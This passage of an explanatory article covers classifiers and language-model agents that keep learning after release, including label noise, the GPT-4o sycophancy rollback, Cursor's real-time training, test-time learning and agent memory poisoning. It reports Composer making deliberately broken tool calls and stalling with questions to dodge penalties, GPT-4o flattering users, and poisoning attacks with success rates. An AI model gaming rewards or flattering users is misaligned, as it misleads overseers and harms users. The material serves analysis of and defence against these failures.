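Each $\sigma$ is the average distance from $x$ to the most similar examples of that kind, so an image gets a higher strangeness score if it is far from the known examples and close to those already marked as unknown. The weight $\lambda$ is small while there are too few unknown examples to be reliable. As more arrive, the detector gradually becomes an ordinary two-class classifier.

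In their main benchmarks, Doorenbos and colleagues gave the detector 100 images, ten of them unknown, at each of five steps, and they report large improvements over methods from related fields. But each version of the detector learns from labels that the previous version assigned, so an early mistake about F-24 boards can reinforce itself, as with ReNC's prototypes. Even when the labels are correct, they only help the detector reject the boards and don't teach it to read them.

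### What the labels cost

Suppose the fleet sends 10,000 images a day and 1% of them show a sign from a new class. A detector that flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest would send reviewers 80 images of new signs and 495 of known ones. Only 14% of the 575 flagged images would show a new sign. Reviewing them all would take almost an hour and a half a day at the pace of the power-grid operator, who handled 200 log entries in half an hour.

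| New-class images | Share of them flagged | Share of the rest flagged | Reviews per day | New signs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 575 | 80 (14%) |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 508 | 8 (1.6%) |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 1,070 | 80 (7%) |
| 1% | 12% | 5% | 507 | 12 (2.4%) |

In the second row, new signs are rarer, but the amount of work hardly falls. The third row could describe a classifier that has begun to forget its old classes, so that more examples of those classes look unfamiliar. The fourth row uses the rates Hu and colleagues measured for UAPA when the unknown classes came from the same collections as the known ones. A new road sign may be just as similar to the old ones.

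However, the reviewers don't have to look at everything. In the first case, 20 randomly chosen flagged images have a 95% chance of including at least one new sign. Without a detector, the reviewers would need to check 299 random images for the same chance. Noticing that a new sign exists therefore takes few reviews, but collecting 50 labelled examples of it takes about 360, even if all the new images show the same sign.

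The 20 new signs a day that the detector misses are a harder problem, because a training set built from flagged images will contain none of them. They are probably the ones that look most like old signs, such as F-24 boards half hidden behind a lorry. Checking accepted images at random would take about 470 reviews to find each one. It should take fewer reviews to teach the classifier the new class from the flagged examples first, then use it to search the stored images for boards it had accepted as something else.

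### Who supplies the labels

The label for a new official sign can come from the government, which publishes the sign's name and meaning. But some F-24 boards went up before they were official, so a reviewer who relied on the official list would at first have concluded that no such sign existed. Labels can also come from analysts, as with OWAD, or from users. Kim and colleagues mention a chatbot that asks its users what they meant when it doesn't understand them. But anyone can be a user, and the malware studies showed how an attacker can exploit a public source of labels.

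Even honest people may disagree about what the classes are. Kim and colleagues give the example of a dog, which one application should label "dog" and another should label by breed. Similarly, one reviewer might file the F-24 board under "no entry" while another creates a new class for it, and the classifier would then learn two labels for the same sign.

Occasional reviewer mistakes can also put many wrong examples in the new class. Suppose each reviewer judges 95% of the images correctly. Of the 80 new signs in the daily batch, they label 76 as new, but they also label about 25 of the 495 old signs as new, so about a quarter of the new class's examples are wrong. A second reviewer who checks only these 101 images, and makes mistakes independently, would cut that share to under 2%. The second check won't help if both reviewers work from the same faulty instructions.

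When an analyst marks a real intrusion as normal, the detector learns to accept intrusions of that kind and stops sending them for review, so the mistake is hard to notice. The opposite mistake is easier to catch, because a detector trained to treat a harmless backup as an attack will keep flagging backups until somebody notices. Han and colleagues left OWAD's resistance to wrong labels and deliberate attacks to future work. Until that resistance is known, an operator could have a second analyst recheck some of the records that the first one approved as normal.

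## Language models and agents that learn in use

Most language models do not learn from the people who use them. Developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, when they release it, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Praise or correction during a chat leaves the weights unchanged. If an assistant appears to remember someone, its software has saved notes in a separate database and later adds them to the model's input. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) still described fixed weights as the usual practice.

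A deployed system can still change in three ways. Its developer can release new weights trained on users' reactions. The system can adjust some of its weights to the text it is processing. Or it can leave its weights unchanged and save information to read in later conversations. Each method needs an update filter, but some filters for text select the inputs that an image classifier's filter would reject.

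### Learning from users' reactions

The best-known failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from people, and it soon began posting racist messages. The company deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and suspended the experiment. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, but did not identify the vulnerability. The same article reports that users obtained some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while other tweets were Tay's own. Repeating a sentence requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoned learning than its reputation suggests.

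On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic without any attacker being involved. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more likely if it scores well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

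A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals rates the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If one new signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by

$$0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04.$$

If the two new signals each get a fifth of the weight, the difference is $0.6 \times 0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = -0.02$, and training favours flattery. Testing each signal separately would not have revealed this.

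An anomaly detector would not have helped, because ordinary users cast these votes on ordinary answers. The problem was that a vote records whether someone liked an answer at the time, not whether it was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Releasing the update to a small group of users did not reveal the problem either. Those users seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user data was positive. A trial that relies partly on users' votes is likely to miss a fault caused by training on such votes. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It has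 since committed to blocking releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes through a similar cycle several times a day. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains its coding model Composer on live use. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this company post to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor:

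1. collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current model,
2. converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights,
3. runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions,
4. releases it if the results are good.

This takes about five hours. In user trials of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is at least closer to a real outcome than a thumbs-up.

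One of Cursor's problems came from an update filter. Composer uses tools, for example to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an incorrect tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of +1 and a failure −1. An attempt with success probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$, while a discarded example counts as 0, so a broken call is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. If they also get −1, a real attempt is never worse than a broken call.

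This kind of failure is possible because a model that acts can influence which of its own actions the filter excludes. A filter for road-sign pictures can't fail this way, since the classifier doesn't produce the pictures. In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to discover than simulated tasks do. Their post describes no protection against users who deliberately give misleading feedback.

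### Learning from surprising text

Tent and its successors favor confident predictions because they learn from the model's own guesses. A language model can also learn from the text itself, by predicting each word from the words before it and using the actual next word as the label. It therefore learns most from unfamiliar text.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, build a rule on this. They measure how unfamiliar a text of $T$ tokens is by its perplexity,

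$$P(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Their method, TLM, trains the model to lower the perplexity of users' questions, without seeing any answers. It ignores questions with a perplexity below about 20 and gives the others the weight

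$$S(x) = 0.1 \times \frac{P(x)}{20}.$$

EATA's entropy threshold does the opposite.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on questions from four specialised fields. The score measures how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers, and higher is better.

| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.245 | 0.083 | 0.127 | 0.233 |
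| Tent | 0.078 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| EATA | 0.208 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.126 |
| Lower perplexity, all questions | 0.319 | 0.126 | 0.233 | 0.322 |
| TLM, with selection | 0.321 | 0.132 | 0.237 | 0.324 |

Entropy minimisation harmed the model, while learning from the questions helped it. But the selection rule contributed little and excluded only 228 of 5,000 training steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues claim to improve on the original models by at least 20% in these fields, but in their results Llama2-13B improved by only 16% on finance.

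In those tests, the model adapted to the whole set of questions before answering them. When it had to answer while still adapting, the medicine score rose only from 0.127 to 0.134, though the agriculture score reached 0.158. In this setting, selection cut the number of training steps by 70%, because many questions fell below the threshold as the model became familiar with the subject. The rule therefore automatically reduces learning once the model has adapted to a change, as POEM's betting test does.

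The weight has no upper limit, however, which makes the rule vulnerable to junk. A difficult medical question with a perplexity of 40 gets a weight of 0.2, while a page of random characters with a perplexity of 2,000 gets a weight of 10. In the published formula, the weight also multiplies the perplexity itself, which increases the junk page's gradient by another factor of 50 relative to the question's. Hu, Zhang and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, which limits how far one page can move the model. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which preserved the model's general knowledge better than training all its parameters.

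Another weakness is that the method depends on learning the question helping with the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues checked this on question-and-answer pairs and found that the gradients for the question and the answer pointed in compatible directions in 98.75% of batches. Random characters have no right answer, so there is no answer gradient for theirs to be compatible with. The procedure would also train the model on a question that contains a made-up fact, because each next word is a correct label for the text even when the text is false.

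Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, also favour surprising inputs, but they confine the learning to a memory module. This is a small network $M$ whose weights keep changing while the larger model reads a long text. For each token, the model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the memory should learn to return the value when given the key. Its error is $\ell = \|M(k) - v\|^2$, and the gradient of this error serves as the measure of surprise. The update is

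$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ controls how strongly the current token changes the memory, $\eta_t$ how much of the previous update carries over, and $\alpha_t$ how much the memory forgets. The carry-over lets the memory keep learning from the passage after a surprising moment, because the later words may matter even if they are less surprising.

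If the memory is a single number, currently 0, and $\theta = 0.05$, an ordinary value of 1 moves it by 0.1, but an anomalous value of 50 moves it by 5. With $\eta = 0.5$, the anomaly moves the memory by another 2.5 at the next token and 1.25 at the one after, unless other inputs counteract it. The capped loss from changepoint detection instead limits the influence of such a value. In a full-scale memory, mainly inputs with similar keys would correct a false entry, so one about a rare subject could remain until the memory forgets it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, half of the entry is gone after 69 tokens.

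Titans can learn during training to set $\theta$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ differently for different inputs, so it may learn to disregard some kinds of junk, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will disregard new kinds. The damage should at least be temporary. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a related memory, points out that typically nothing carries over to a new context once a system clears such a memory.

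Behrouz and colleagues tested models with up to 760 million parameters. They report that Titans beat other recurrent models and ordinary models with the same context window, and could find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens. A fact hidden in unrelated text is out of place, so a memory can do well on this test by keeping sentences that don't fit their surroundings. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

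### Learning from the majority answer

Some methods return to learning from the model's own guesses, but choose the guesses by vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer each unlabelled question 64 times and use the most common answer as the label. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that label and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

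Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score fell slightly on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each test, the model adapted on the same questions used to grade it, but training on one mathematics set also improved its results on the others.

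Surprisingly, this works on AIME, where the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were nevertheless correct, because the wrong answers were scattered. When the majority answer used as the label was wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% may be less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct while training still favours a wrong answer. Suppose that 11 of 64 attempts agree on the same wrong answer, five are right, and the other 48 give various other wrong answers. Those 48 correctly receive no reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct. But only the 11 attempts that share a wrong answer are rewarded, so training on this problem favours that answer. Any benefit must come from problems on which the most common answer is right and from skills that carry over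 between problems. This fits the finding that a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest level of another mathematics test and only 17 on the hardest.

Wang, Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model may usually give the right answer but happen to give a wrong one more often in a small sample, which more votes can fix. Or the model may usually give the wrong answer. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time, a vote of 15 attempts is wrong 79% of the time, and a vote of 65 attempts about 95% of the time. Without outside information, nothing distinguishes such a majority from a correct one.

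Their method learns more cautiously from questions where the votes are divided. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it would still treat a wrong answer as reliable if nearly all the votes agreed on it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also sets stricter conditions for accepting a majority answer as right, and uses votes to identify answers that are probably wrong.

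Voting treats an anomalous question much as softmax treats an F-24 board. It picks one answer and rewards it, even when the question has a false premise and may have no right answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then gains votes from round to round, and proposes checking the answers with a tool. The tool provides evidence that does not depend on the model's votes, but only for questions it can check.

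### Why a stored falsehood outlasts the conversation

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a browser or an email account. Many agents keep notes on their users and past work. If a false statement on a web page misleads an agent that keeps no notes, the effect usually ends with the conversation. But if an agent saves the statement, its software can retrieve it weeks later and add it to the model's input. The statement then appears without the page it came from, so it looks like part of the agent's existing knowledge.

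Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that one successful write to an agent's memory is enough to affect later conversations. Suppose a misleading page has a 2% chance of affecting an agent that reads it. Over a hundred such conversations, an agent without memory goes wrong in about two. An agent with memory has an 87% chance of storing at least one false record, which can then affect any later conversation that retrieves it.

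Agents also save information in ways their users may not notice. Some follow a standing instruction to keep whatever seems relevant, and some condense a long conversation into a summary when they run out of space. Others turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. If the procedure contains a harmful step that causes no error, each successful run seems to confirm the procedure.

Dash, Ge and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, with attacks that reached the agent only through outside content. On average, 50.46% of the attacks succeeded. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit, even though the same behaviour makes memory useful. Defences against malicious instructions gave only partial protection, because a false statement may not look like an instruction.

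*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,227 cases. Without poisoned memories, the models responded correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. With poisoned memories and no defence, they gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy on clean memories and the highest rate of corruption, so a more capable model was not safer here.

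These rates depend on the test conditions and do not measure how often attacks happen. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier study claimed success rates of over 95% for planting false records and, on most datasets, over 70% for using them to change the agent's behaviour. It adds that the study largely used idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that some attacks require direct access to the memory or the agent. Another works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

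In November 2026, IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told the magazine that researchers were mainly the ones demonstrating it. But Dash, Ge and colleagues cite real-world incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

### Checking, labelling and expiring memories

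Gao, Xia and colleagues found that checking each record before saving it stopped many attacks that relied on a single, openly false record. The checks were much less reliable when several harmless-looking records became misleading in combination, or when a record mattered only in a particular later situation. When the software saves a record, it can't know which other records the model will read alongside it.

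Gao, Xia and colleagues measure such combinations by deleting records and observing how much the response changes. If $\Delta_i$ is the change from deleting record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change from deleting records $i$ and $j$ together, the interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose correcting a wrong answer counts as a change of 1. If the wrong answer needs both records, deleting either one or both corrects it, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If only one record is responsible, $\Omega = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If either record alone is enough to cause the error, deleting just one has no effect but deleting both corrects the answer, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. Deleting records only one at a time would miss this last case.

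A record of each memory's provenance (where it came from and when) helps after a problem appears. An operator who discovers a bad source can then delete everything that came from it, including records that look harmless. According to Dash, Ge and colleagues, current agents have no robust way to track provenance. Language models also can't reliably identify which of several sources a statement in their input came from, so the surrounding software should label the text before passing it to the model. If the agent condenses five sources into one summary, the summary needs all five labels. Otherwise, a false statement from one of those sources survives in the summary after the operator deletes the original.

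Expiry limits how many undetected false records accumulate. If an agent stores one false record every hundred days and keeps everything, it will have three or four after a year. If unconfirmed records expire after 30 days, it will have 0.3 on average. Expiry also deletes true records that nobody has confirmed, and it does little to protect against a false record that the agent uses within the 30 days. Kasabji recommends review and expiry for records from doubtful sources, and human approval for payments, contracts and other actions that can't be undone.

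People can read and delete individual records in memory, usually without rolling back or retraining the model, which is an advantage over learning in the weights.

### What a language model can treat as foreign

A language model trained on much of the public web has no list of known classes, unlike the road-sign classifier. Hu, Zhang and colleagues apply "out of distribution" to text with specialised terms, as in medicine or law, and to text with dialects, slang or unusual requests. Both are changes in style or subject that the model should usually adapt to. Neither group includes false statements in plain English.

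An agent that sends parcels to a supplier may find a note saying that the supplier has moved. A false note can use the same words as a true one, apart from the address. A detector allowed to reject 5% of true notes would then catch only about 5% of false ones, by the inequality given earlier for poisons that resemble ordinary data. Perplexity measures whether the wording is familiar, which has little to do with whether the supplier has moved.

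The source of the note is more informative. Suppose that one in five notes announcing a new address is true, so the odds are 1 to 4. If a message from the supplier's verified account is 20 times as likely when the move is real as when it isn't, it raises the odds to 5 to 1 in favour. A second, independent confirmation that is ten times as likely when the move is real raises them to 50 to 1. A web page that copied the first message adds nothing. Dash, Ge and colleagues found that agents tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so they can mistake such copies for further evidence when they summarise.

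Consistency with existing records is a poorer guide. The note contradicts the agent's stored address, but so would any note about a genuine move, and an agent that rejected every contradiction would never update the address. Asking the same model 64 times would mostly measure how consistent its answers are. A contradiction is still a good reason to ask someone.

Outcomes provide the strongest evidence if they measure the right thing. Code that passes independent tests probably works, and an edit that stays in a program for months was probably useful. But this evidence comes late, and for personal advice it may never come. It can also mislead. If the agent sends a parcel to the new address and the courier reports that it was delivered, the agent learns only that someone there accepted it.
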